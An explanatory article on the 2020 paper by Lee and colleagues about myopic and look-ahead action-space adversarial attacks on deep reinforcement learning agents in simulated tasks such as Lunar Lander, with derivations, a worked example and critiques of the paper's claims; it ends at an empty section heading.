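# Spatiotemporally constrained action-space attacks on deep reinforcement learning agents

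## Reinforcement learning agents and attacks on their actions

An action-space attack alters a trained agent's chosen command before it reaches the motors or simulator. The agent has learned by trial and error, through reinforcement learning, to control something such as a walking robot, a vehicle or a landing craft in a simulator. *Spatiotemporally Constrained Action Space Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lee, Ghadai and colleagues, AAAI 2020) introduces two such attacks. They are "spatiotemporally constrained" because the attacker has a fixed amount of interference to divide among the agent's motors (space) and successive moments (time). The Myopic Action Space (MAS) attack treats each moment separately. The Look-ahead Action Space (LAS) attack first simulates the moments to come, and it generally did more damage with the same total interference.

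### States, actions and rewards

Reinforcement learning runs as a loop. At each timestep t, the agent receives a state sₜ, a list of numbers describing its situation, and picks an action aₜ. The environment, meaning everything outside the agent, returns a numerical reward R(sₜ, aₜ) and a new state. Lee and colleagues write the new state as sₜ₊₁ = E(sₜ, aₜ), where E stands for the rules that determine the next state. The loop repeats until the episode ends, for example with a crash or a safe landing.

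Training aims to maximize the cumulative reward, the sum of all rewards in an episode, so a good agent will accept a small loss now for a larger gain later. Many researchers discount later rewards. In *Robustifying Reinforcement Learning Agents via Action Space Adversarial Training*, a follow-up from the same laboratory, Tan, Esfandiari and colleagues (2020) multiply a reward k steps ahead by γᵏ, where γ is between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 100 ten steps away counts for about 35 now.

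The agent's policy is its rule for getting from a state to an action. One way to find a good policy goes through the Q-function. Q(s, a) is the cumulative reward that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible from then on. It satisfies a recursive equation:

Q(sₜ, aₜ) = R(sₜ, aₜ) + max Q(sₜ₊₁, a′), with the maximum over all next actions a′.

The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the value of the best action available afterwards. Given the exact Q-function, the best policy is to take the action with the highest Q-value in every state. In *deep* reinforcement learning, a neural network approximates the Q-function or the policy, because a continuous state has too many possible values to list in a table. An attacker who can read the network can use it to find a bad action as easily as a good one.

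### The two kinds of agent

Lee and colleagues wanted their attacks to work on more than one sort of agent, so they trained two.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the policy directly. The network takes in the state and outputs a probability distribution over actions, from which the agent draws its action. In the PPO agent that Tan and colleagues describe, this distribution is a Gaussian, a bell curve centered on the most likely action. A further output, the critic, helps with training by estimating how valuable the chosen action is.

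A deep Q-network (DQN) learns the Q-function instead, and the agent takes the action with the highest Q-value. Double DQN reduces DQN's tendency to overestimate these values. Both methods compare a short list of actions, such as the buttons on a game controller, so they don't suit a control that varies continuously, such as a throttle. For continuous actions, Lee and colleagues used normalized advantage functions, which restrict the form of the Q-function. The network outputs a single best action for each state, and the Q-value falls with the weighted square of the distance from that action, so the agent doesn't have to search for the best one.

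The PPO agent's actions contain some randomness from its training, whereas the Double DQN agent always has one preferred action in a given state, and this difference matters to an attacker. For either agent, an attacker can use the network's weights to find how the agent rates the possible actions, as probabilities for PPO and as Q-values for Double DQN. Both MAS and LAS start from those ratings.

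### Lunar Lander

The main experiments of Lee and colleagues use Lunar Lander, a small two-dimensional simulation in which the agent must land a spacecraft on a pad. According to Gymnasium's *Lunar Lander* page, which documents the simulator's current version, the state has eight numbers: the craft's horizontal and vertical position and velocity, its angle and angular velocity, and two yes-or-no values for whether each leg touches the ground. The craft starts at the top centre of the screen with a random push.

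In the continuous version, an action has two dimensions, each ranging from −1 to 1. One controls the main engine, which is off when the value is below 0 and otherwise runs at 50% to 100% of full power. The other controls the side engines. The left one fires below −0.5, the right one fires above 0.5, and neither fires in between.

Because of these dead zones, the same small change to an action can affect one engine and not another. Suppose the agent sends (−0.05, 0.2), which leaves every engine off, and an attacker adds 0.1 to both numbers. The main engine's value rises to 0.05, which turns it on at 52.5% of full power, while the side engines' value rises to 0.3, which still leaves them off.

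The reward at each step increases as the craft gets closer to the pad and slows down, and decreases as it tilts. Each leg touching the ground adds 10 points. Each frame of main-engine fire subtracts 0.3 points, and each frame of side-engine fire subtracts 0.03. A safe landing adds 100 points, a crash subtracts 100, and an episode counts as solved at 200. An attacker can therefore ruin a score by crashing the craft or by wasting fuel, since about 333 frames of main-engine fire subtract as many points as a crash.

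### Attacks on what the agent observes

Early research on attacking trained agents focused on their inputs. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) slightly altered the screen images given to agents playing four Atari games. They used the fast gradient sign method, which calculates whether brightening or darkening each pixel would make the agent's preferred action look worse, then shifts every pixel by the same small amount in the harmful direction. In many cases, a shift of 0.001 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1 cut the agent's score by half or more, though a change that small is lost when the image is stored in ordinary 8-bit form. Agents trained with each of the three methods they tested were vulnerable, and those trained with DQN were the most vulnerable.

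Huang and colleagues altered every frame. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, pointed out that many of these alterations are unnecessary. In Pong, confusing the agent has no effect while the ball is far from the paddle, but may lose it the point when the ball is about to arrive. They measured how strongly the agent preferred its highest-ranked action to its lowest-ranked one, and attacked only when the gap passed a threshold. On average over five Atari games, attacking 25% of the timesteps did as much damage as attacking all of them.

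That result made timing part of the attacker's problem two years before LAS. However, it limits only the number of attacked timesteps, so the attacker cannot trade a weaker perturbation at one timestep for a stronger one at another. In another attack, Lin and colleagues combined a network that predicts future video frames with a planning algorithm to lure agents to a chosen target state within 40 steps. It succeeded more than 70% of the time in three of the five games. Lee and colleagues credit this work with taking the agent's dynamics into account, but doubt that the method would scale.

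### Attacks on what the agent does

In an observation attack, the attacker falsifies what the agent observes, but the environment still carries out the action the agent chooses. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) defines the observation attack as one that leaves the transition from state and action to next state unchanged. In an action-space attack, the agent sees the true state sₜ and chooses an action aₜ as it was trained to, but the attacker adds a perturbation vector δₜ to the action before the environment receives it. The environment E then produces the next state sₜ₊₁ = E(sₜ, aₜ + δₜ).

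An agent can respond to an attack on its actions because it still observes the true state at the next step. Suppose an attacker holds the lander's main engine off for a single timestep. The craft picks up speed, but the agent observes this and can answer with more thrust. An attacker who falsified the speed reading could keep the agent from reacting at all. Because the agent can correct for an action attack at every step, the attacker does lasting damage only by causing speed or tilt that the agent cannot undo in time.

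According to the survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024), a false observation immediately affects one perception and one decision, whereas a perturbed action changes the course of the environment itself. This contrast may be overstated, since an action chosen from a false observation also changes the lander's course. Tan and colleagues remark that the networks tend to diverge badly once they are on an undesirable trajectory, so an agent that sees its true state has a chance to recover but may not do so.

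In an engineering system, an actuator such as a motor, valve or steering gear turns the agent's action into movement, so an action-space attack can represent a compromised actuator. Xiao, Peng and colleagues (2019), in *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, imagine malicious code in the actuator's hardware, or a flaw in the Bluetooth link that lets an intruder change the control signal in transit. The same mathematics covers faults and disturbances that no attacker caused. For Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, a perturbed action can represent a sudden shove or a constant opposing force, and a robot that is heavier than its designers assumed behaves as if a force were opposing its movement. Control engineers had already studied attacks on actuators, including ones that a monitoring system cannot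 detect, and controllers that restore stability afterwards, but they worked from explicit mathematical models of the system rather than trained networks.

### The question of priority

In January 2019, Tessler and colleagues posted a preprint describing an adversary that adds a bounded perturbation to the agent's selected action. The environment receives (1 − α)a + αā, where a is the agent's action, ā is the adversary's, and α sets the adversary's share. *Spatiotemporally Constrained Action Space Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, by Lee and colleagues, went online as a preprint later that year, on 5 September. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, an October 2025 survey by Wu, Wang and colleagues, nevertheless credits Lee and colleagues with first extending adversarial attacks from the state space to the action space. The survey may have omitted the earlier method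 because it was designed to train sturdier agents. Lee and colleagues include that method in their own table of earlier work and list it as working on the action space.

Xiao and colleagues also published earlier, in July 2019. They sorted attacks into those on observations, on actions and on the environment's dynamics, and tested one attack on action selection, in which they trained a second network to distort the victim's Q-values and lower its return. They reported that this worked on two Atari games, a driving simulator and two simulated robots, and that larger distortions did more damage. Because the attack changes how actions are scored and not the finished command, the work of Tessler and colleagues is the clearer precedent.

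The survey also seems to misclassify the attack by Lee and colleagues. A table lists it as made during training by an attacker without knowledge of the network, but their paper describes an attack on a trained agent by someone who has its weights. Lee and colleagues can fairly make a narrower claim, that MAS and LAS compute each perturbation on the spot from the victim's own network, whereas Tessler's and Xiao's groups both had to train an adversary beforehand. In their own comparison, LAS is also the only action-space method that takes the agent's dynamics into account.

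### What the attacker has, and what the attacker may spend

The threat model, the list of things the attacker can do and knows, is generous. Lee and colleagues assume three capabilities:

- access to the stream of actions, so that the attacker can alter each command directly;
- access to the agent's training environment, so that the attacker can run simulations forward and see where a perturbation leads;
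- knowledge of the trained network and its weights, which makes the attack a white-box attack.

Tan and colleagues also assume that the victim, which they call the nominal agent, keeps observing and reacting as usual and has no active defence. Nothing compares the command sent with the command received. Real installations may well have such a check, since, as they note, traditional fault-tolerant controllers observe errors and correct for them.

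An insider, or an engineer deliberately testing the system, might have all three capabilities this attacker needs. Xiao and colleagues consider tampering with the surroundings, such as the surface of a road, more realistic than tampering with observations or actions, because it requires no access to the agent's software. However, Huang and colleagues found that perturbed images built for one network often fooled another network trained for the same task, though less effectively. This is at most a hint that an attacker could perturb actions without the exact weights, because the finding concerned observations.

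An attacker who can change commands without limit could crash a lander by switching off its engines, without needing simulations or the agent's weights. The problem is therefore interesting only when the attacker has a budget. Lee and colleagues interpret this budget as either the energy needed to influence an actuator or a limit on how conspicuous the interference may be. They did not measure whether anyone would notice their attacks.

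A norm measures the size of a perturbation so that it can be compared with a budget. For example, δ = (0.3, −0.4) raises the main-engine command by 0.3 and lowers the side-engine command by 0.4. Its ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute values, 0.7. Its ℓ2 norm is the ordinary length of the vector, √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5. Its ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute value, 0.4. If the per-step budget b, the largest perturbation allowed at a single timestep, is 0.5, δ is within budget under ℓ2 and ℓ∞ but over it under ℓ1.

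The norm also affects how an attacker will want to distribute the budget. Under ℓ1, a budget of 0.5 allows a shift of 0.5 in one command or 0.25 in each of the two, so spreading the perturbation doesn't increase the total shift. Under ℓ2 it allows 0.5 in one or about 0.35 in each, and under ℓ∞ it allows the full 0.5 in both. An ℓ1 limit therefore favours a few large changes, while an ℓ2 limit favours many moderate ones. Lee and colleagues used both ℓ1 and ℓ2 to divide a perturbation among the engines and to divide the budget among timesteps.

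## How the myopic and look-ahead attacks are computed

With the myopic attack, MAS, the attacker chooses one perturbation at a time. It should cost the agent as much reward as possible over the rest of the episode, supposing that nobody interferes again. Lee and colleagues write the problem as

minimize R(sₜ, aₜ + δₜ) + Σ R(sⱼ, aⱼ) over δₜ, subject to ‖δₜ‖ ≤ b.

The sum covers every later timestep j until the episode ends, and ‖δₜ‖ is the size of the perturbation under the chosen norm. The attacker solves this problem again at each timestep, and any unused part of the per-step budget b does not carry over.

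The method of solution is projected gradient descent. The gradient of the reward is a list of slopes, one for each command, which show how the reward changes as that command rises. Moving the action against the gradient lowers the reward. Each timestep then takes three operations:

1. Move the action downhill: â = aₜ − η∇R, where η is the step size.
2. Find the raw perturbation: δₜ = â − aₜ.
3. Project δₜ onto the ball of radius b, the set of all perturbations whose norm is at most b. The result is δₜ′, and the environment receives aₜ + δₜ′.

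The attacker can take several gradient descent steps before projecting. Tan and colleagues, who later used MAS to train more robust agents, kept taking steps until the action changed by no more than a set tolerance, because a fixed number of steps might not reach a really bad action.

Operation 3 is the spatial projection, and it divides the budget among the engines. Under ℓ2 it shortens the perturbation without changing its direction, so with b = 1 a raw perturbation of (3, 4) becomes (0.6, 0.8). Under ℓ1 it uses soft-thresholding, which subtracts the same number λ from the absolute value of every component and sets anything that would fall below zero to zero. For (3, 4) the right λ is 3, and the result is (0, 1): the side engines get the whole budget and the main engine is left alone. (The paper's supplement prints the ℓ2 projection as plain division by the norm. Taken literally, that would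 also stretch a perturbation smaller than the budget until it used the budget up, which a projection should not do.)

### The surrogate reward

The attacker doesn't know the true reward function R, so Lee and colleagues compute the gradient from a surrogate reward. They use the agent's Q-value for Double DQN and its probability density over actions for PPO. Using the probability density assumes that the actions the agent is likely to take earn a high reward.

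The Q-value fits the MAS objective well because it combines the immediate and later rewards, both of which the attacker wants to lower. MAS is therefore less short-sighted than its name suggests, although it does not account for later perturbations.

The PPO surrogate is cruder. Take a single command with a Gaussian policy of mean μ and standard deviation σ. The density of action a is

π(a) = exp(−(a − μ)² / 2σ²) / (σ√(2π)),

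its slope is

dπ/da = −π(a)(a − μ) / σ²,

and a downhill step therefore moves the action to

a + ηπ(a)(a − μ) / σ².

Since η, π(a) and σ² are all positive, the added term has the same sign as a − μ, so the attack pushes each action further from the mean. Suppose the agent's mean for the main engine is 0.4. The attack adds thrust if the agent draws 0.45 and removes thrust if it draws 0.35, whether the craft is falling too fast or climbing away from the pad. Commands of 0.2 and 0.6 have the same density, even if one leads to a crash and the other only wastes fuel. The attacker can therefore tell which actions the agent is unlikely to choose, but not which direction would reduce the reward most.

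The formula carries some information about where to push. If the agent draws its two commands independently, the push on each is proportional to (a − μ)/σ². A typical draw lies about σ from the mean, so the typical push is proportional to 1/σ. The attack therefore usually pushes hardest on the command that the agent varies least, which may well be the one that matters most.

The slope of the bell curve is zero at the mean, so gradient descent can't move an action that starts there. This is a problem because Lee and colleagues describe the PPO agent as taking its most probable action, which is the mean. Tan and colleagues avoid it by starting from an action drawn at random. The steps then grow until the action is one standard deviation from the mean and shrink after that as the curve flattens, so the procedure converges.

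The Double DQN agent has a similar peak. Its continuous actions come from normalized advantage functions, which *Continuous Deep Q-Learning with Model-based Acceleration* (2016) defines by

Q(s, a) = V(s) − ½(a − μ)ᵀP(a − μ).

Here V(s) is the value of the state, μ is the agent's best action, and P is a matrix that sets how steeply the Q-value falls in each direction. From P, the attacker can tell which engine the agent estimates would be more harmful to disturb. P doesn't show whether to push the action above or below μ, because overshooting and undershooting by the same amount give the same Q-value. This agent always chooses μ, where the slope is zero. For PPO, Lee and colleagues calculate the gradient from the formula for the distribution, but for Double DQN they sample adversarial actions at random and estimate the gradient numerically. The random sampling also moves the search away from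 μ, so it doesn't get stuck where the slope is zero.

### Planning over a window

The look-ahead attack, LAS, replaces the per-step budget with a window budget B for the next H timesteps. The attacker now chooses a whole list of perturbations, Δ = [δₜ, δₜ₊₁, …], to solve

minimize Σ R(sⱼ, aⱼ + δⱼ) + Σ R(sⱼ, aⱼ) over Δ, subject to ‖Δ‖ ≤ B.

The first sum covers the window and the second covers the rest of the episode. ‖Δ‖ is a mixed norm: one norm measures each perturbation, and a second norm, possibly a different one, measures the resulting list of sizes. (The paper labels the two norms p and q, and the letters swap roles between the main text and the supplement. The printed sum also runs over H + 1 timesteps, though the comparison with MAS requires H.)

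To compare the two attacks, Lee and colleagues set the MAS budget at each timestep to b = B/H, where B is the LAS budget for a window of H timesteps. With a window budget of 3 over 5 timesteps, MAS gets 0.6 at each. Both attackers have the same total budget, but only the LAS attacker can divide it unevenly across the timesteps.

The attacker needs a simulator and a copy of the agent to run in it. At the start, the real environment and the simulated one get the same random seed, so that chance events turn out alike in both. At every real timestep, the algorithm then runs as follows:

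1. Empty the list of planned perturbations. If the last window has run out, restore H and B to their full values.
2. In the simulator, let the agent choose its action, compute a raw perturbation from the gradient of the surrogate, and add it to the list.
3. Advance the simulator by one timestep with the agent's *unperturbed* action. Repeat steps 2 and 3 to the end of the window.
4. Compute the size of each raw perturbation.
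5. Project the list of sizes onto a ball of radius B. This is the temporal projection, and it gives each timestep its own budget.
6. Project each raw perturbation onto its own budget, as in MAS.
7. Add the first perturbation to the agent's real action and discard the others.
8. Subtract what was spent from B, subtract 1 from H, and plan again at the next timestep.

Control engineers call this kind of re-planning a receding horizon. It limits the harm from simulation errors because each plan starts from the state the real system has reached. The window here shrinks with each timestep. With H = 5, the attacker plans over five timesteps, then four, and so on down to one, for an average of three. Lee and colleagues mention the alternative of sliding a window of constant length along the episode, but they chose the shrinking window so that LAS and MAS would have equal budgets.

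Each new plan requires the simulator to be in the current real state. The printed algorithm gives both environments the same random seed but has no step for bringing the simulator back to that state. The attacker could restart the simulator and replay all the past actions, including the perturbations. At timestep 200, this would mean repeating about 200 timesteps to look ahead at five or fewer. Over an episode of 300 timesteps with H = 5, the replays would add up to 44,850 simulated timesteps, against about 900 for the planning itself. A simulator that can save and reload its state would avoid nearly all of this. Replay also works only if the same seed and actions always reproduce the same state, which is reasonable to expect of Lunar Lander but not of a physical machine.

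### A worked example

Suppose H = 3 and B = 3, and the simulation gives raw perturbations of (0.6, 0.8), (1.2, 1.6) and (3, 4). Their ℓ2 sizes are 1, 2 and 5. In practice the raw values would change at each re-plan, but here they stay fixed to keep the arithmetic simple. The attacks then spend the following amounts:

| Timestep | Raw size | MAS | LAS, ℓ1 in time | LAS, ℓ2 in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
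| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1.54 |
| Total | 8 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

MAS has b = 3/3 = 1, so it cuts every perturbation down to 1.

LAS with ℓ1 temporal projection applies soft-thresholding to the sizes 1, 2 and 5, which means subtracting λ from each and replacing any negative result with zero. Setting λ to 2 leaves 0, 0 and 3, which add up to the budget of 3. The attacker therefore uses none of the budget at the first timestep and plans again with sizes 2 and 5 and the full budget. λ is again 2, so the second timestep also gets nothing and the third gets all 3.

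LAS with ℓ2 temporal projection scales all the sizes by the same factor, which is the remaining budget divided by their ℓ2 norm. The norm of (1, 2, 5) is √30, about 5.48, so with a budget of 3 the factor is 3/5.48 = 0.548 and the first timestep gets 0.55. This leaves a budget of 2.45. The norm of (2, 5) is √29, about 5.39, so the new factor is 2.45/5.39 = 0.455 and the second timestep gets 0.91. The last timestep gets the remaining 1.54.

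These totals depend on how one reads step 8. The printed instruction, B ← max(0, B − δ′), subtracts a vector from a number. The natural reading is that the attacker subtracts the norm of δ′, which keeps the total within B. The first ℓ2 plan allots 0.55, 1.10 and 2.74 to the three timesteps. Its ℓ2 norm is 3, as required, but the sizes add up to 4.38, so an attacker who carried out that plan unchanged would use nearly 50% more than MAS. Subtracting the norms prevents this and reduces the third timestep's allotment from 2.74 to 1.54.

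The spatial projection then converts these amounts into shifts in the commands. Under ℓ2, the third perturbation is (0.6, 0.8) for MAS, (1.8, 2.4) for LAS with ℓ1 in time, and about (0.92, 1.23) for LAS with ℓ2 in time. In Lunar Lander each command runs from −1 to 1, so a shift larger than 2 has no more effect than a shift of 2, and part of the 2.4 would be wasted. Neither printed algorithm accounts for these limits when dividing the budget.

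The amounts in this example also depend on the size of the raw perturbations, which the attacker's step size η affects. If the perturbations were half as large (0.5, 1 and 2.5), their ℓ2 norm would be about 2.74, so the first plan would fit the budget without scaling. After re-planning, the ℓ2 amounts would be about 0.50, 0.93 and 1.57, close to what they were before. The ℓ1 amounts would change much more, to about 0.17, 0.67 and 2.17. How sharply ℓ1 concentrates an attack therefore depends partly on how the attacker tunes the gradient steps.

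The supplement derives the projection for ℓ1 in both space and time, ℓ2 in both, and ℓ2 in space with ℓ1 in time. It does not derive the projection for ℓ1 in space with ℓ2 in time, which the experiments also used. For that pairing, the two-stage procedure still keeps the perturbations within budget, but it may not give the nearest allowed set.

### What looking ahead contributes

Each gradient in LAS concerns the surrogate at only one timestep, so LAS does not find the most damaging *sequence* of perturbations, in which the early ones set up the later ones. A diagram in the paper by Lee and colleagues accurately describes the simulated agent and environment as a means of computing MAS for each step. Wu and colleagues write in their survey that LAS uses dynamic programming, a family of methods that find the best sequence of decisions, but the algorithm printed in Lee and colleagues' paper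 contains no dynamic programming.

In step 3, the simulator advances with the unperturbed action, so the perturbation planned for the third timestep suits the state the agent would have reached if its first two actions had not been perturbed. Suppose that tilting the lander now would make a burst of main-engine thrust push it sideways two timesteps later. An attacker who optimized the whole sequence could choose the tilt so that the later burst would have this effect. A LAS attacker could find that combination only by luck, because it plans the burst for an untilted craft. When the third timestep arrives, the attacker computes a new perturbation for the craft's actual state. It can therefore exploit the effects of earlier perturbations, but it never chooses a perturbation to prepare for a later one.

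The objective's printed constraint, sⱼ₊₁ = E(sⱼ, aⱼ), also omits the perturbation, so each δⱼ affects only its own term in the sum and the shared budget is the only link between timesteps. This may be a mistake, since Lee and colleagues say that the formulation forces the attacker to take the agent's dynamics into account. The omission occurs in the MAS objective, the LAS objective and the algorithm. The code released with the paper could differ from the printed steps.

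As printed, the look-ahead step determines how much of the budget to use at each timestep, based on how steep the surrogate is. This makes sense for the Double DQN agent, because a steep Q-function means that the agent expects a deviation to reduce its return sharply. It is harder to justify for the PPO agent, whose surrogate is steepest when the policy is narrow, meaning that the agent is sure of what to do. But some PPO networks use the same σ in every state. The size of a raw perturbation would then depend only on how far the agent's sampled action fell from the mean, and the simulation would not help the attacker choose when to attack.

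### The convergence theorem

Lee and colleagues also argue theoretically that descending the surrogate has the same effect as descending the true reward. They treat the surrogate's gradient as the true gradient plus noise and apply a theorem about noisy gradient descent. Roughly, if the function is bounded and smooth enough, and the noise terms are independent, bounded, equally strong in all directions and zero on average, then with a suitable step size the descent will very probably end up near a local minimum.

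The theorem comes from *Escaping From Saddle Points* by Ge, Huang and colleagues (2015). They explain that a little noise keeps gradient descent from getting stuck where the slope is zero but the function has not reached a minimum, provided that the function curves downward in at least one direction there. They call this condition the strict saddle property. The peak of the PPO agent's bell curve is such a point, so the theorem is relevant to the attack. However, the restatement by Lee and colleagues omits the strict saddle property from its assumptions. It also states that the search converges in a number of iterations that grows like a power of the logarithm of 1/η², whereas the original bound grows roughly like 1/η² itself. For η = 0.01, 1/η² is 10,000 and its natural logarithm is about 9.

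The constraints also differ. Ge and colleagues prove their result for equality constraints and leave inequalities to future work, but an attack budget is an inequality because the attacker may use less than b. One could argue that the ℓ2 case still fits, since an attacker who always uses the full budget stays on the surface of a ball, which is a smooth equality constraint. This argument doesn't extend to ℓ1, because its ball has corners.

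The assumption about noise is the most doubtful. Lee and colleagues say that the independence of the noise is "hard to verify" and that it is difficult to tell whether the theorem's conditions hold in a given case. The assumption may also be false, because a surrogate's errors may be systematic. If the agent rarely used full thrust in training, its network's estimates for full thrust may be wrong in the same way every time the attacker uses them. A consistent error keeps pushing the search in the same wrong direction, whereas independent errors tend to cancel over many steps. The random sampling used for the Double DQN agent does add noise, but it scatters around the slope of the Q-function, not the slope of the true reward.

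Even if every assumption held, the theorem would guarantee only a local minimum, meaning a perturbation that no small adjustment could make worse for the agent. A much more damaging perturbation might exist elsewhere. The theorem also applies to a single fixed function, whereas a LAS attacker faces a new function at every timestep and splits a budget across timesteps by a rule the theorem doesn't cover.

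## What the attacks did to trained agents

Lee and colleagues attacked seven trained agents in five simulated tasks, and LAS generally lowered their scores more than MAS did with the same total budget. Lunar Lander and Bipedal Walker each had one PPO agent and one Double DQN agent. In Bipedal Walker, a two-legged robot with motors at its hips and knees earns at least 300 points for crossing the terrain and loses 100 if it falls, according to the Farama Foundation's *Bipedal Walker* page. The other three were PPO agents in MuJoCo, a physics simulator for jointed bodies, where they controlled a one-legged hopper, a running robot called Half-Cheetah and a pair of walking legs called Walker. The PPO results for Lunar Lander are in the main paper, and the rest are in its supplement.

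Each agent faced two versions of MAS, with ℓ1 or ℓ2 projection in space, and four of LAS, one for each pairing of ℓ1 and ℓ2 in space and time. As a baseline, Lee and colleagues also added a random perturbation no larger than b at every timestep. They ran ten episodes for each attack at each combination of budget and horizon:

| Task | Agent | Commands | B | b when H = 5 | b when H = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
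| Lunar Lander | PPO, Double DQN | 2 | 3, 4, 5 | 0.6, 0.8, 1.0 | 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 |
| Bipedal Walker | PPO | 4 | 7, 8, 9 | 1.4, 1.6, 1.8 | 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 |
| Bipedal Walker | Double DQN | 4 | 3, 4, 5 | 0.6, 0.8, 1.0 | 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 |
| Hopper | PPO | 3 | 2, 3, 4 | 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 |
| Half-Cheetah, Walker | PPO | 6 | 2, 3, 4 | 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 |

The paper presents the scores as box plots, with no table of means or medians, so the results below compare the attacks but don't give exact losses.

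### How large the perturbations were

Although a budget limits each attack on actions, few of these attacks are small relative to the range of commands, which run from −1 to 1 in all five tasks. The smallest per-step budget, 0.2, is a tenth of that range. The budget reaches 1.0, or half the range, in Lunar Lander and 1.8 for the PPO agent in Bipedal Walker, which is enough under ℓ2 to shift all four joints by 0.9 at once. A LAS attacker can make much larger changes in a single timestep. For comparison, Huang and colleagues disrupted Atari agents by shifting pixels by a thousandth of their range.

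Part of a large perturbation may have no effect. Lunar Lander's source file *lunar_lander.py*, in a release later than the experiments, clips each command to between −1 and 1 before it reaches the engines. If the agent sends 0.9 and the attacker adds 0.6, the engine gets 1.0, so the attacker has used 0.6 of its budget to change the command by 0.1. MuJoCo can also clamp each actuator's input to a fixed range, depending on a per-actuator setting in DeepMind's *MjActuator.cs*, part of that simulator's software.

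Lee and colleagues left the detectability of the attacks to future work. A monitor that compared the commands sent with those received would probably detect a shift of a tenth of the range at every timestep. It is harder to guess whether someone watching only the craft's movements would notice.

### Scores by task

The clearest result comes from the PPO agent in Lunar Lander, where only LAS lowered the agent's score with B = 3 and H = 5. With B = 5, MAS also lowered it visibly, and LAS lowered it severely. Lee and colleagues call this critical because earlier research had often found fixed-budget attacks harmless below some threshold. An engineer who tested this agent with MAS at 0.6 per timestep would have judged it safe, although an attacker using LAS could do real damage with the same total budget over five timesteps.

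The attacks harmed Double DQN agents more than PPO agents in both tasks where Lee and colleagues tested both. They suggest that the randomness in PPO's training makes it more robust. That may explain the difference, but the Double DQN agents may also have faced a stronger attack, since Q-values are the better surrogate for reward. Comparing the two kinds of agent under the random baseline, which uses neither agent's surrogate, could help separate these explanations, but Lee and colleagues don't make that comparison.

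In Bipedal Walker, MAS was also sometimes effective against the PPO agent, though LAS was still generally stronger. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the robot's four closely interdependent joints and conclude that the agent is more sensitive than the lander's. But they also gave the attacker about twice the budget, 7 to 9 instead of 3 to 5. Elsewhere in the supplement, they explain that the PPO agent needed a higher budget than the Double DQN agent because it was more robust. Because both the task and the budget changed, the experiment can't show that walking is easier to disrupt than landing.

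At equal budgets, MAS affected the MuJoCo agents differently. It lowered the whole distribution of Half-Cheetah's scores even at B = 2. In Hopper and Walker, it lowered the median and made the scores more variable, but some episodes seemed unaffected. One possible reason is that Walker is partly a balancing task. The Farama Foundation documents a bonus for keeping the figure "healthy", which depends partly on its height, so a push that doesn't topple it may lower the score only slightly. At the default setting, the direct penalty for running all six motors at full torque subtracts only 0.006 points per timestep, so nearly all the damage must come from disturbed movement.

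The abstract of *Spatiotemporally Constrained Action Space Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* describes LAS as doing "significantly more" damage than MAS, but the paper reports no statistical test or repeated training runs. Without repeated runs, the ten episodes show only how one trained agent handles different starting conditions, not whether another agent trained the same way from a different random seed would fail similarly. The agreement across tasks is better evidence. If neither attack were stronger, the chance of LAS doing more damage to all seven agents would be 1 in 128. This calculation is rough, because four versions of LAS were compared with two of MAS and "generally stronger" allows exceptions.

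### A few strong pushes or many weaker ones

LAS did more damage with ℓ2 projection in time than with ℓ1. To find out why, Lee and colleagues plotted the size of the perturbations over 100 timesteps of single episodes. Lunar Lander simulates 50 timesteps per second, so each plot covers two seconds, and a five-timestep window lasts a tenth of a second.

Against the Double DQN agent in Lunar Lander, the ℓ1 attack came in regular spikes with pauses between them, while the ℓ2 attack never fell to zero. The same type of agent showed a similar contrast in Bipedal Walker. Lee and colleagues argue that extra force at one moment brings diminishing returns and that the pauses let the agent recover. In their example, a brief ℓ1 attack turns off the lander's main engine, but the agent can fire it again in time to prevent a free fall. The ℓ2 attack doesn't give the agent that chance, and the lander soon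 drifts too far off course to recover.

The simulator turns the main engine off when the action sent to it is 0 or less, so pushing the action further below 0 wastes the attacker's budget. Suppose the agent sends 0.4 at each of five timesteps and the attacker has a window budget of 3. A shift of −0.4 is enough to stop the engine. If the attacker uses all 3 at once, the engine stops for one timestep and 2.6 is wasted. Using 0.6 at each timestep instead stops the engine for all five, so the craft accelerates downwards for five times as long.

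This can't be the whole explanation, because MAS spreads its budget more evenly than any version of LAS and still did less damage. Spreading the budget also fails where an actuator doesn't respond to small commands. The lander's side engines fire only beyond ±0.5, so if the agent sends 0, a perturbation of 0.3 at every timestep never fires them, while one of 0.6 at every second timestep does. The best attack in these tasks seems to lie between perfectly even and highly concentrated, and the best balance could differ on a machine with different thresholds.

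The PPO agent's episode in Lunar Lander is weaker evidence than it looks. The ℓ1 attack dropped to zero at timestep 30 and stayed there, while the ℓ2 attack remained strong. Lee and colleagues interpret this as an example of the agent getting time to recover. But the LAS budget resets with every window, and the attacker can use whatever remains at the window's last timestep. Under the printed algorithm, the attack should stay at zero for 70 timesteps only if the raw perturbations shrink to zero. The ℓ1 attacker therefore seems to have used far less budget than the ℓ2 attacker in this episode, which would help the agent recover regardless of the attack's timing.

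The PPO agent in Bipedal Walker was an exception. The ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks were both spread fairly evenly and used smaller perturbations than in the other cases. This agent had learned to keep one knee bent and drag itself along with the other leg. Lee and colleagues speculate that such a stable gait leaves little room for perturbations. A stable gait would explain why the perturbations did little harm, but not why they were small. Another possible explanation is the large budgets used for this agent. If the raw perturbations already fit within the budget, neither projection shrinks them, and the two attacks become nearly identical.

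### Which actuators drew the attack

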